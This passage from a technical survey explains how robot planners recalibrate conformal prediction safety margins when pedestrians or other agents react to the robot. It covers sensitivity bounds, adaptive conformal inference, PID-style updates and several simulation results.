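The confidence width allows for sampling error. The last term allows for people's reactions, and τ is the largest increase in the miss rate that the engineers expect per metre of change. Suppose 1% of the errors recorded at 2 m exceed 1.3 m, the confidence width is 2 percentage points, and τ is 10 points per metre. Lowering the margin to 1.3 m gives 1% + 2% + 7% = 10%, so the margin can go no lower in this step. Plain recalibration would have lowered it straight to 0.5 m. The engineers can then use the next batch, recorded at 1.3 m, to justify another reduction.

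Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every threshold in the sequence keeps the risk below the limit and the last one brings it within a chosen distance of that limit. So the method doesn't stay overly cautious if it has enough data. Otherwise, it returns the safe starting threshold.

Recalibrating a margin can require a lot of data. Consider an example with a 10% limit, a final miss rate of at least 5%, τ as above and 90% confidence for the whole sequence. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, 5,000 crossings per round are too few, so the car stays at 2 m. With 10,000 per round, the car can proceed but may need up to 28 rounds. Li and colleagues use tighter bounds, which would reduce these numbers.

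The experiments used credit data with simulated applicants who adjusted their features to get approved. Each round had 2,000 applicants, and the limit on average loss was 0.3. When τ was at least as large as the true sensitivity, measured at no more than 1.38, the risk stayed within the limit, as guaranteed. Even with τ at 0.5, the final risk was below the limit. A larger τ made the steps smaller and the sequence longer.

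The guarantee depends on τ, which engineers have to choose before they have seen how people react to smaller margins. Li and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to choose it. But if pedestrians switch abruptly from waiting to crossing when the margin drops below some value, no finite τ is large enough, and coverage can fall far below its target at the step that crosses this value. Designers may know more about how far a new margin can move the robot and the people around it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, and Cherenson and Panagou, use limits on this movement to guarantee coverage after each update.

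## Keeping each episode safe while the policy changes

Plain recalibration, as Binny and Dixit propose it, gives no guarantee for the rounds before the margin settles. In the worked example, it left the car 30 cm short for a whole batch of crossings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues close this gap by adding an allowance to each calibrated margin: an upper limit on how much the next policy could increase the forecast errors. Their method goes like this:

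1. Start with a margin that is known to be large enough, such as 2 m.
2. Plan with this margin and run the resulting policy for a batch of crossings.
3. Take the largest forecast error in each crossing and compute the calibrated margin q for this policy.
4. Work out a limit M on how much the next policy could increase anyone's largest error.
5. Choose a new margin r that is at least q + M, plan with it, and go back to step 2.

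Steps 4 and 5 depend on each other, because M depends on the next policy, which depends on r. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call each pass through steps 2 to 5 an episode, but each pass includes many crossings, all driven with the same policy.

### Carrying the guarantee over to the next policy

The calibrated margin q is valid only for the policy that produced the data. To extend it to a new policy, the proof compares two versions of the same future crossing. The same pedestrian starts from the same place with the same intentions, but the car follows the old policy in one version and the new policy in the other. If the largest forecast error is always at most M higher under the new policy than under the old one, then whenever the old version stays within q, the new version stays within q + M. At least 90% of crossings stay within q under the old policy, so at least 90% stay within q + M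 under the new one. This requires M to be a correct limit, but nobody has to observe both versions.

This approach applies adversarially robust conformal prediction, which researchers developed for inputs that an attacker may have altered by a limited amount. In robot planning, the alteration comes from the change of policy rather than from an attacker.

When the errors shift, the total variation bound lowers the guaranteed coverage, whereas this method widens the margin. Suppose every pedestrian's largest error grows by 10 cm under the new policy, and the errors used to lie within a few centimetres of each other. The old and new distributions then hardly overlap, so the total variation bound guarantees almost nothing, but adding 10 cm to the margin restores the full 90%. The total variation bound works better if one pedestrian in a hundred reacts by jumping 2 m to the side, because the total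 variation distance is then only about 0.01, while M has to be about 2 m.

### How far a new plan can move a pedestrian

To find M, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues trace a change in the car's controls through to the pedestrian's path. Let x(t) be the car's state, u(t) its control, y(t) the pedestrian's state, and ν(t) her intentions and other chance influences:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t+1) = g(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t))

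The engineers need to know only how strongly the pedestrian can respond to a change, not how she moves. Let a and b be the most that f can change per unit change in x and u, respectively, and let c, d and e be the same limits for g with respect to y, x and u. Now take two control sequences that differ by at most Δ at every step, and apply them from the same starting point with the same ν.

At each step, the difference between the two car paths grows by at most the factor a, and the controls add at most bΔ. After T steps it is at most AΔ, where

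A = b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹).

The difference between the two pedestrian paths grows by at most the factor c at each step, and the car adds at most (dA + e)Δ. So the two paths are never further apart than βΔ, where

β = (dA + e)(1 + c + c² + … + cᵀ⁻¹).

Because the forecast is the same in both cases, the triangle inequality implies that the pedestrian's largest forecast error also changes by at most βΔ. This bound is M.

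If c is above 1, β grows exponentially with the length of the run. A c above 1 is normal for a pedestrian who steps away from a car, because one who starts slightly further to the left gets pushed further to the left. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' car-pedestrian simulation, a run has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, and c is about 1.076 as long as the two stay at least 0.8 m apart. This makes β about 190, so according to the bound, changing the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s could move the pedestrian by 19 m. But the simulated car pushes her away at no more than 1 m/s for 5 seconds, so any plan moves her by at most 5 m, and a change of plan can shift her position by at most 10 m. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far too conservative even for moderately long runs.

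### Choosing the next margin

Let π(r) be the plan that the car makes with margin r. The new margin has to satisfy

r ≥ q + β‖π(r) − π_old‖,

where the double bars stand for the largest difference between the two plans' controls at any time step. This is an implicit condition, since r appears on both sides.

One way to solve it is to search over margins. The algorithm tries a margin, makes the plan, checks the condition, and tries a larger margin if the check fails. Once a margin passes, the algorithm looks for a smaller one by bisection. Each attempt requires solving the whole planning problem. Any margin that passes is safe, so missing the smallest one only makes the car more cautious. If q is no larger than the old margin, keeping the old margin and the old plan is always a solution.

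The other way is faster but needs an extra assumption: changing the margin by one metre changes the plan's controls by at most L_U. The product κ = βL_U is the gain, the largest change in forecast error that one metre of margin can cause. The condition becomes

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.

If q is below the old margin, the margin can shrink. Then |r − r_old| is r_old − r, and the smallest solution is

r = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ).

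If q is above the old margin, the margin has to grow, and the smallest solution is

r = (q − κ r_old) / (1 − κ).

In the worked example, where T(r) = 0.9 − 0.2r, the car starts at 2 m and the calibrated margin is 0.5 m. With a gain of 0.2, the next margin is (0.5 + 0.4)/1.2 = 0.75 m, which is exactly what the pedestrian's new behavior requires. The table shows the results for other gains, again ignoring sampling error.

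| Assumed gain | Next margin | Margin required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain recalibration) | 0.50 m | 0.80 m | too small |
| 0.1 | 0.64 m | 0.77 m | too small |
| 0.2 | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | just large enough |
| 0.5 | 1.00 m | 0.70 m | large enough |

If the engineers overestimate the gain, they lose some time. With an estimate of 0.5, the margin shrinks from 1 m to 0.8, 0.76 and then 0.752 m, and stays large enough throughout. If they underestimate the gain at 0.1, the car drives a batch of crossings with a margin almost 14 cm too small. The next calibration gives 0.77 m and the margin grows to 0.79 m. The method therefore corrects itself, but only after a batch with too little coverage.

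The formula for growing the margin is more cautious than the one for shrinking it, because people may become harder to forecast when the car keeps more distance. Suppose the car's margin is 0.5 m, where the required margin is 0.8 m. With a gain of 0.2, the formula sets the next margin at 0.875 m, although 0.75 m would be enough. The next margin rises steeply with the gain, to 1.25 m at a gain of 0.6 and 3.5 m at 0.9.

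### Which gains are small enough

The safety guarantee holds for any margin that satisfies the condition, whether or not the gain is small, as long as M is correct and the planner finds a plan.

Only the formula for growing the margin requires a gain below 1. If each extra metre of margin could add a metre or more to the errors, enlarging a margin that is too small might never make it large enough. In the example where plain recalibration diverged, T(r) = 1.8 − 1.4r. With a gain of 1.4 and perfect data, the shrinking formula reduces the margin from 0.8 m to the fixed point of 0.75 m in one step. But if sampling error then gives a q of 0.76 m, the growing formula has no valid solution, and the engineers have to return to a larger margin they know is safe.

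Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence only for gains below 1/3. Let e be the old margin's distance from the fixed point and η the sampling error in q. When the margin grows, the new distance is at most

(κe + κe + |η|) / (1 − κ).

One κe comes from the calibrated margin and the other from the old margin in the formula. Without sampling error, each round multiplies the distance by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. When the margin shrinks, the denominator is 1 + κ, so κ only needs to be below 1. With unlimited data, a car that starts above the fixed point would only shrink its margin, because each new margin is at least as large as required. The stricter condition matters because sampling error can make the margin grow.

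Sampling error also limits how close the margin gets to the fixed point. If the error never exceeds C, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of the fixed point, where κ is the gain. For C = 2 cm, this bound is 5 cm with a gain of 0.2 and 20 cm with a gain of 0.3.

### What sampling error adds to the margin

With real data, q has to allow for sampling error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the calibration-conditional correction from the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, which raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs and δ is the calibration risk, the accepted probability that q is too small. With a 10% failure level and a 5% calibration risk, the quantile level rises from 90% to 93.9% with 1,000 runs and to 98.7% with 200.

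Cherenson and Panagou apply the same approach to teams of robots, but with a less wasteful correction. They calculate the required rank exactly from the binomial distribution, which is equivalent to using the Beta distribution directly.

The table shows the score each method selects. The distances are the average margins if the errors follow an exponential distribution with a true 90% quantile of 0.5 m.

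| Runs | No correction | Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Cherenson and Panagou |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 901st, 0.50 m | 940th, 0.61 m | 916th, 0.54 m |
| 200 | 181st, 0.51 m | 199th, 1.06 m | 188th, 0.60 m |

With 200 runs, the cruder correction doubles the margin. A car that starts at 2 m with a gain of 0.2 would go to 1.22 m, compared with 0.83 m under the binomial method. The binomial method needs at least 29 runs to give a finite margin, while the cruder correction needs at least 170. Both assume that the runs are independent, so ten crossings by the same commuter don't count as ten runs.

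### Twenty rounds at 5% each

The 5% risk that calibration fails applies to a single round. Over 20 rounds, the union bound shows only that the probability of at least one failure is at most 20 × 5% = 100%, which is no guarantee. The convergence proof adds up the risks in the same way, so it also gives no guarantee after 20 rounds at 5%.

Cherenson and Panagou state a slightly stronger guarantee, that the next calibration succeeds with probability at least 95% whatever happened in earlier rounds. This lets us multiply the probabilities instead of adding the risks, which would guarantee nothing over 20 rounds. All 20 calibrations then succeed with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which is still a weak guarantee.

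To be 95% confident that calibration succeeds in all 20 rounds, the engineers can allow each round a 0.25% risk of failed calibration. With 1,000 runs per round, the cruder correction then selects the 956th smallest score instead of the 940th. With 200 runs, the correction exceeds 10 percentage points, so the margin is infinite, while the binomial method selects the 192nd smallest score. Engineers who plan many rounds should therefore decide in advance how to divide the total risk among them. But a failed calibration need not be dangerous, since coverage may be only slightly below 90%.

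### A car and a pedestrian who steps away

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the simpler one, a car drives toward a goal while a pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s. The car's presence pushes her away at up to 1 m/s, and the push weakens with distance. They deliberately used a forecast that ignores this push and has her walking straight. The car must stay at least 0.8 m away from her. Each round has 1,000 runs, the coverage target is 90%, and the calibration risk is 5%.

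They compared five ways of setting the margin:

| Rule | New calibration each round | Allowance for reactions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit condition, by search | yes | yes | stayed at the target |
| Explicit formulas | yes | yes | stayed at the target |
| Naive recalibration | yes | no | near zero in early rounds, then recovered |
| One-time calibration | no, first round only | yes | fell to near zero |
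| Calibration on runs without interaction | no | no | fell to near zero |

Both versions of the new method started with the largest allowed margin and came down to about 0.78 m, and planning costs fell along the way. In the early rounds, the search gave a slightly larger margin than the explicit formulas (0.80 m instead of 0.78 m in round 3, counting from zero). This is a little surprising, since the explicit formulas rest on a cruder bound and should be more cautious if both versions use the same sensitivity constants.

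The rules that didn't recalibrate kept margins of about 0.54 m. These margins let the car take more efficient paths, but the pedestrian almost always left the predicted region. Adding the allowance for reactions didn't fix one-time calibration, because the allowance bounds only the change since the last round, which is of little use when the calibration data are many rounds old.

Naive recalibration failed early for the same reason as in the worked example: the first calibration data came from very cautious driving.

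Coverage drops to almost zero partly because the simulated pedestrians behave so much alike. They all respond to the car by the same formula, and chance adds only about 11 cm of typical variation in each direction by the end of a run. The forecast errors are therefore similar in size, and a margin that is 24 cm too short falls below nearly all of them. Real pedestrians differ more from one another, so coverage would probably fall less sharply. The simulation is good evidence that the allowance for reactions works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how large the allowance would have to be on a street.

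### Six quadcopters

In the other simulation, one quadcopter flew to a goal among five others, which followed navigation policies learned with penalties for collisions. Each round used 200 runs for calibration and 100 for testing, and the gain was 0.6. The experiment did not include the implicit search because it would have required too many planning runs.

The first margin was 8 m. Calibration gave about 1.31 m, so the shrinking formula set the next margin to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the margin had fallen to 1.02 m. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter's reward for progress toward its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

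No collisions occurred under any of the four rules, including the two that kept a fixed margin of about 1.31 m. Coverage also didn't collapse under naive recalibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained among agents that avoid collisions, so changing the ego agent's margin had very little effect on their behavior. Collisions were also unlikely because even the smallest margins were around 1 m, and a collision meant coming within about 0.12 m.

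The new method ended with a smaller margin and a higher reward than naive recalibration. But both rules stop changing the margin only when it equals the calibrated one, so the theory gives no reason to expect the allowance to lead to a better end point. There may be several such end points and the two methods reached different ones, or the difference may be due to chance.

The setup also differs from the theory in three ways. The gain of 0.6 is well above 1/3, so the convergence proof doesn't apply, although the margin did shrink steadily. A safety filter adjusted the ego agent's controls during the flight, whereas the proof assumes a control sequence fixed in advance. The researchers also calibrated a separate margin for each of the five other agents and used the largest. This covers each agent in 90% of runs, but the misses can occur in different runs for different agents, so in the worst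 case at least one of the five leaves its region in half of all runs.

Cherenson and Panagou avoid this problem by computing one score for the whole team in each run. If every agent must stay within the margin, the score is the largest error among the agents, just as the largest error over an episode covers all its time steps. Dividing the failure level among the five agents would require several thousand runs with the cruder correction.

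### Policies that respond during the run

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call their method an "episodic open-loop planner". Open-loop means the car chooses all its controls before the crossing begins and carries them out whatever the pedestrian does. With model predictive control, the controls depend on the pedestrian's movements, so two runs with the same margin have different controls, and two policies can respond differently when she steps aside in the same way.

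*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to policies that choose each control from the robot's current state. The problem differs slightly because the margin allows for errors in a learned model of the robot's own motion, and no other agents react. But the same circular dependency arises, because a new margin takes the robot into states where the model may be more or less accurate.

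A single calibration can fail badly, as in a one-dimensional system that must stay above zero. The learned model has the direction of the control wrong, so a command meant to increase the state decreases it. The policy used for calibration happens to be safe in every run. The safety filter then uses the calibrated margin to push harder away from zero, which actually pushes the system toward it. For some parameters, every run exceeds the calibrated error bound and becomes unsafe.

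To bound the effect of a policy change, the follow-up also needs a constant for how strongly the policy responds to a change in the robot's state. This constant appears in the exponent of the sensitivity bound, so the bound can become extremely large over long runs if the policy responds strongly. If the policy also responds to a pedestrian, a similar bound would have to include her reaction to the robot, the robot's response to that reaction, and so on.

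In one test, the follow-up used a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, near which the model mispredicted the robot's direction of motion. Over 20 rounds with 200 calibration runs each and a gain of 0.3, the margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38, with most of the drop in the first two rounds. The new method covered 99.8% of runs against a target of 90%, compared with 87.2% for naive recalibration and 66.8% for calibrating once. Much of the new method's excess coverage probably comes from the correction for having only 200 runs, which in this paper selects the 198th smallest score. All three methods avoided every collision, so they again differed in coverage but not in observed safety. In a pendulum test, calibrating once worked well too.

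### Where the gain could come from

The guarantee depends most on the gain, or on β if the engineers use the implicit condition. Cherenson and Panagou show how to derive the gain carefully when the whole system is known. In one of their simulations, six drones, some light and some heavy, carry a load together, and the margin allows for errors in the force that each drone applies. They derived gains of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones from the control rules and limits on the force errors. They then ran the same missions with different margins but the same random influences. In every pair of runs, the score changed by less than the derived gain allowed.

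After five rounds of 500 missions, the final margins covered 99.93% of missions for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. But the researchers could derive these gains because they had designed the drones' control rules and knew how the drones affected each other, and nobody has such equations for pedestrians.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from data instead. The engineers choose a grid of margins, run the planner and the people's reactions at each one, and take the steepest slope between any two points. Under some conditions on the data, they can use statistical results to turn this slope into an upper limit with a known confidence. If the limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the confidence in each round falls from 95% to 90%.

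On a road, however, this requires driving with the small margins before knowing whether they are safe. In a simulator, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated people behave.

The grid also has to be fine enough to show where pedestrians switch from waiting to crossing. Suppose the required margin rises by 0.3 m as the car's margin falls from 0.8 to 0.7 m, and is constant elsewhere. A grid of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m would show a slope of at most 0.6, while the true slope reaches 3.

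The engineers can make the task somewhat easier by limiting the slope of T directly. The original proof limits how much the error can change for every single pedestrian, but a safe margin only has to be at least T(r). If q is at least T(r_old) and T changes by no more than κ per metre, then

T(r) ≤ T(r_old) + κ|r − r_old| ≤ q + κ|r − r_old| ≤ r.

This allows a few people to react abruptly, as long as they don't change the 90% quantile by much. The slope is also easier to measure than individual reactions, because it doesn't require testing two policies on the same pedestrian.

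Engineers can check their assumed gain by trying an intermediate margin. In the worked example, engineers who assumed a gain of 0.1 could try a 1 m margin before reducing it to 0.64 m. The required margin would have risen from 0.5 to 0.7 m, a slope of 0.2, so they would learn that their gain was too low while the car still had 30 cm to spare. With 1,000 runs at each margin and exponentially distributed errors, the difference would be far larger than sampling error. The check fails if people react much more strongly below 1 m than above it.

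### A safe start and a plan that exists

The method also needs a first margin that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any policy the car is allowed to follow. Physical limits can provide such a margin. If a pedestrian never moves faster than 2 m/s and is forecast to walk at 1 m/s, she can be at most 15 m from her forecast position after 5 seconds. But with a 15 m margin, the car could not pass her on most streets. A smaller first margin must be supported by other evidence, such as a long series of test drives with a safety driver.

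A correct margin guarantees safety only if the planner finds a path that respects it. Shrinking the margin keeps every previously allowed path available, but growing it can leave the car without a path. Stopping may then be the best choice, but people react to a stopped car too, and the calibration data include those reactions only if the car also stopped in earlier rounds.

Cherenson and Panagou's algorithm falls back to the first safe margin if no new margin satisfies the condition. This works only if that margin is still safe many rounds later. By then, for example, pedestrians may have learned that the car always yields and may step out more readily. The sensitivity bound covers how pedestrians react during a crossing, but not what they have learned from earlier crossings.

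The explicit formulas also need a finite L_U, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove for convex planning problems with a unique best plan. As with the contraction theorem, this requirement fails if the car switches to the other side of the pedestrian at some margin. The implicit condition handles such a switch better because it uses the actual change in plan, and it rules out the switch if β times that change is too large.

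### Fixed controls on a real street

Fixing the controls in advance is a serious restriction even for short maneuvers. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the same control sequence and forecast for every crossing in a round, so all the crossings have to start in nearly the same way, but real encounters begin at different distances and speeds. The car could choose a control sequence for each starting situation and then keep to it. The proof should still work if Δ is the largest change of plan in any of these situations, but a large change in one would then increase the margin for all of them.

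A car that ignores pedestrians for 5 seconds is also unacceptable, whatever its coverage. Engineers can add an emergency brake without losing the guarantee if the brake acts only after the pedestrian has left the predicted region. Until then, the crossing is identical to one without the brake, so the brake can reduce the harm after a forecast miss but can't change the probability of one. A brake that acts earlier, say whenever someone hesitates at the curb, changes the policy, so the engineers would have to include it in both the calibration runs and the sensitivity bound.

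## Updating the margin during a run

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fix the plan and the margin before each crossing, so a pedestrian who behaves unexpectedly affects the margin only in the next round. Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin at every time step, depending on whether the latest forecast held. It requires no limit on how strongly people react and no calibration data from before the run. But it controls only how often forecasts miss over a long run, which is much weaker than a guarantee for one crossing.

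### One update for every hit or miss

The method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, who tested it on stock market data. It keeps a working failure level α(t), which can differ from the target δ, and updates it after every step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(δ − e(t)).

Here e(t) is 1 if the forecast missed and 0 if it hit, and γ is the learning rate. With a target of 10% and a learning rate of 0.05, a miss changes the level by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045. A hit raises it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

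A lower level means a larger margin. The planner stores recent forecast errors, say the last 30, and uses the one at position 31 × (1 − α(t)), rounded up:

| Event | Working level | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 28th smallest error |
| One miss | 0.055 | 30th smallest, which is the largest |
| Second miss in a row | 0.010 | infinite |
| Five hits | 0.035 | largest error again |

After two misses in a row, the margin becomes infinite because the formula calls for the 31st smallest error and only 30 are stored. With more stored errors the margin would stay finite for longer, but it is always infinite when the level is zero or below.

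With a much smaller learning rate, changes in the level rarely affect the margin. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin to block unsafe actions in a planner that is uncertain about the robot's own position. Its worked example has a target of 5%, a learning rate of 0.0008 and 30 stored errors. The margin is the largest of the 30, and it would take about 375 hits in a row to move it to the second largest, or 23 misses in a row to make it infinite. Nearly all changes in the margin therefore come from errors entering and leaving the window.

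### Why the bound holds for any errors

The proof by Gibbs and Candès has two steps. The first is to show that the level can't fall below −γ. Each miss lowers the level by less than γ, so a level of zero or more can't drop below −γ in one miss. Once the level is below zero, the margin is infinite, so the next forecast can't miss and the level rises.

Second, adding up all the updates over T steps gives

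α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(δT − number of misses).

Because the left side is at least −γ, it follows that

number of misses ≤ δT + (α(1) + γ)/γ.

With our numbers, the last term is 0.15/0.05 = 3. The robot has at most 8 misses in 50 steps and at most 103 in 1,000. It also has at least 0.1T − 19 misses, by the same argument with the upper limit on the level, 1 + γ.

Neither step involves a probability distribution, so the limit on the number of misses holds even when the errors depend on each other, on the weather or on what the robot did a moment ago. A pedestrian who knew the algorithm and tried to cause as many misses as possible still couldn't exceed it. This makes adaptive conformal prediction attractive when people react to the robot.

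The learning rate determines how useful the bound is over short periods. At Sheng and colleagues' rate of 0.0008, the last term is about 63, so the bound guarantees nothing for a 50-step crossing.

However, the proof depends on allowing an infinite margin. A forecast region that covers the whole street certainly contains the pedestrian, but the planner can't find a path that keeps the car outside it. So the guarantee on misses holds even when the robot influences the pedestrian, partly because the planner is allowed to fail in such cases.

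### The planner of Dixit and colleagues

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, brought the method into robot planning. They wanted to handle cases such as a pedestrian who stops because a robot has come too close, which the earlier planner by Lindemann and colleagues had excluded by assumption. At every time step, their planner does the following:

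1. It observes the positions of the robot and the other agents.
2. It forecasts the others' positions for each of the next H steps.
3. For each look-ahead time, it compares the latest observed position with the forecast that it made that many steps ago. For three steps ahead, for example, it checks the forecast from three steps ago.
4. It updates a separate working level for each look-ahead time and computes a margin from the stored errors for that look-ahead time.
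5. It plans H steps ahead and keeps the corresponding margin from each forecast position.
6. It executes the first control and starts again.

The separate margins let the robot pass close to where someone will be in a tenth of a second and keep more distance from where they may be in half a second.

The theorem guarantees that the probability of satisfying the safety constraint at the next step, averaged over a long run, is at least 1 − δ minus a term that shrinks with time. It covers only forecasts one step ahead, which is 0.05 seconds in the paper's drone simulation. It also assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at every step.

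### Errors that arrive late

The restriction to one step comes from the delay in scoring forecasts. A forecast for ten steps ahead can be scored only ten steps later, and by then the margin has changed. Dixit and colleagues compare the forecast's error with the margin at the time of scoring, not the margin the planner used when it made the forecast. These margins are the same for one-step forecasts, but for longer ones the count of misses no longer measures how often the error exceeded the margin the planner used.

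A robot can store each margin with its forecast and compare the error with that margin once the outcome is known. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a bound for a method of this kind. The bound allows only τ − 1 more misses with a delay of τ steps than with immediate feedback, so forecasts ten steps ahead add at most nine misses, however long the run.

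The drawback is overshoot, because the robot issues several forecasts before it sees the effect of an update, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out. Suppose a pedestrian turns around and all ten outstanding forecasts miss. With a learning rate of 0.05, these misses lower the level from 0.1 to −0.35, and restoring it takes 90 hits. At 20 steps per second, that is 4.5 seconds, and the margin is infinite for most of that time. Under Dixit and colleagues' rule, the margin would be infinite after two misses and the delayed errors that arrived next would count as hits, so the planner would recover sooner. But some of those hits would be forecasts for which the robot had kept too little distance.

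*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes another solution, running ten copies of the algorithm in turn. Each copy then receives its feedback before its next forecast, but learns from only a tenth of the data. Other methods use the correlation between successive errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes one that predicts part of the coming error and includes that prediction in the update.

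### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone that had to avoid a frisbee. The planner looked ten steps ahead, ran 20 times per second, and used the last 30 errors. It used ten learning rates between 0.0008 and 0.13 in parallel and weighted them by past performance. The forecaster was linear, so it could not fully capture the frisbee's curved flight. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each method and failure level.

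| Method | Feasible, 2.5% level | Avoided the frisbee | Feasible, 5% level | Avoided the frisbee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 83.8% | 99.2% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Bootstrap estimate of the forecast variance | 87.4% | 100% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Kalman filter with Gaussian errors | 97.1% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |

The avoidance rates count only the runs in which planning was feasible. Across all runs, adaptive conformal prediction is known to have avoided the frisbee in about 83% and 81%, compared with 97% and 98% for the Kalman filter. The frisbee did not necessarily hit the drone in the remaining runs, but a real drone would need a fallback for when its planner found no solution.

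The adaptive drone also flew closer to the frisbee. Its closest distance at the 2.5% level averaged 2.91, compared with 5.27 for the Kalman filter and 14.2 for the bootstrap. Dixit and colleagues consider this an advantage because the drone wastes less space. They attribute the infeasible runs to sudden changes in the margin when the learning rate is too large.

A frisbee doesn't react to a drone, so the experiment tests how well the planner handles a poor forecaster, not how well it handles people who react to its plan.

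### Adjusting the margin directly

Much of the trouble comes from adjusting a failure level and then converting it into a distance. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the distance itself:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η(e(t) − δ).

With a 10% target and η = 0.1 m, a miss adds 9 cm to the margin and a hit removes 1 cm. Two misses in a row add 18 cm instead of making the margin infinite. The long-run miss rate again approaches the target for any sequence of errors that never exceeds some limit, and the update doesn't use the limit's value. For errors of up to 1 m, the miss rate over T steps differs from 10% by at most 11/T.

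The name comes from PID control, a standard three-term method for steering a machine toward a set value. The update above is the proportional term. The integral term adds a correction based on the sum of all past deviations from the target, and this correction grows without limit if there have been too many misses. The integral term ensures long-run coverage even if the errors have no upper limit. The third term is a forecast of the next margin, so the margin can grow before the misses occur.

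### CoCoNav

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the proportional and integral terms for a robot in a crowd. It keeps a separate margin for each look-ahead time and compares errors that arrive late with the stored margins. Its score is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for all tracked pedestrians. This covers everyone at once but can be cautious. For example, if the forecasts for nine people are each off by 10 cm, the score is 30 cm.

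The planner first treats the margins as penalties, so it finds a path even when no path satisfies them all. If that path doesn't keep the full margins, the planner checks a small set of alternatives, such as slowing down, holding still or turning while braking, and executes the best one that does. If none does, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

This record appears in the safety bound. The share of steps with too little clearance is at most

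δ + a remainder + the share of steps with no certified action or an untracked pedestrian.

If no action passes in 15% of steps and tracking is perfect, a 10% target allows violations in 25% of steps, plus the remainder. This bound is less impressive than a theorem that assumes a plan always exists, but an engineer can compute it from the robot's logs. The remainder shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log T. If its scaling constant is 1, it is still about 26 percentage points after 500 steps.

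Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in simulated crowds of 4, 8 and 12 people with three movement patterns, with ten runs per combination. CoCoNav reached the goal in 80–100% of runs and collided in at most 10%. The planner by Dixit and colleagues rarely collided but often ran out of time. With eight people walking toward the robot, it took 102 seconds, while CoCoNav took 39. In one run, Dixit's planner made a large detour loop, and its speed commands oscillated strongly.

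A separate test compared the ways of updating the margin, with eight people walking in random directions:

| Update | Reached the goal | Collisions | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Proportional | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
| Proportional and integral | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting the distance directly. The integral term barely changed navigation, but it brought the margins closer to the true errors for forecasts twelve steps ahead (an average gap of 0.46 instead of 0.54). The runs counted as "reached the goal" evidently include some with a collision. If each row comes from ten runs, collision rates of 10% and 20% are one and two collisions, so the test gives little evidence about which update is safer. Even zero collisions in ten runs would be compatible with a true collision rate of 26%. Guo and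 colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot, so it can work with onboard sensors and computers.

### Adjusting the decision instead

Because a forecast miss need not affect the robot, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the prediction regions and update the planner's caution from the losses it actually incurs. A number λ indicates how aggressively the robot acts:

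λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)),

where ε is the acceptable average loss. A loss above ε makes the robot more cautious, and a loss below ε makes it bolder.

The proof adds up the updates as before. An infinite region guarantees a hit, but caution doesn't guarantee a small loss, so Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the robot is "eventually safe", meaning that if it stays cautious enough for K steps, its average loss over those steps is acceptable, whatever the other agents do. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) makes the same assumption for several robots that plan separately.

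This assumption is about how people react to the robot, so the robot's influence on them matters again. If a car stops, the assumption may hold on a wide road but not in a crowd that keeps pushing forward.

In their navigation test, Lekeufack and colleagues used recordings of pedestrians on a busy university campus. The loss was based on the distance to the nearest person, with a target of 2 m. With their method, the robot crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds at the three higher learning rates but collided at the lowest. The planner with adaptive conformal prediction took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every learning rate tested.

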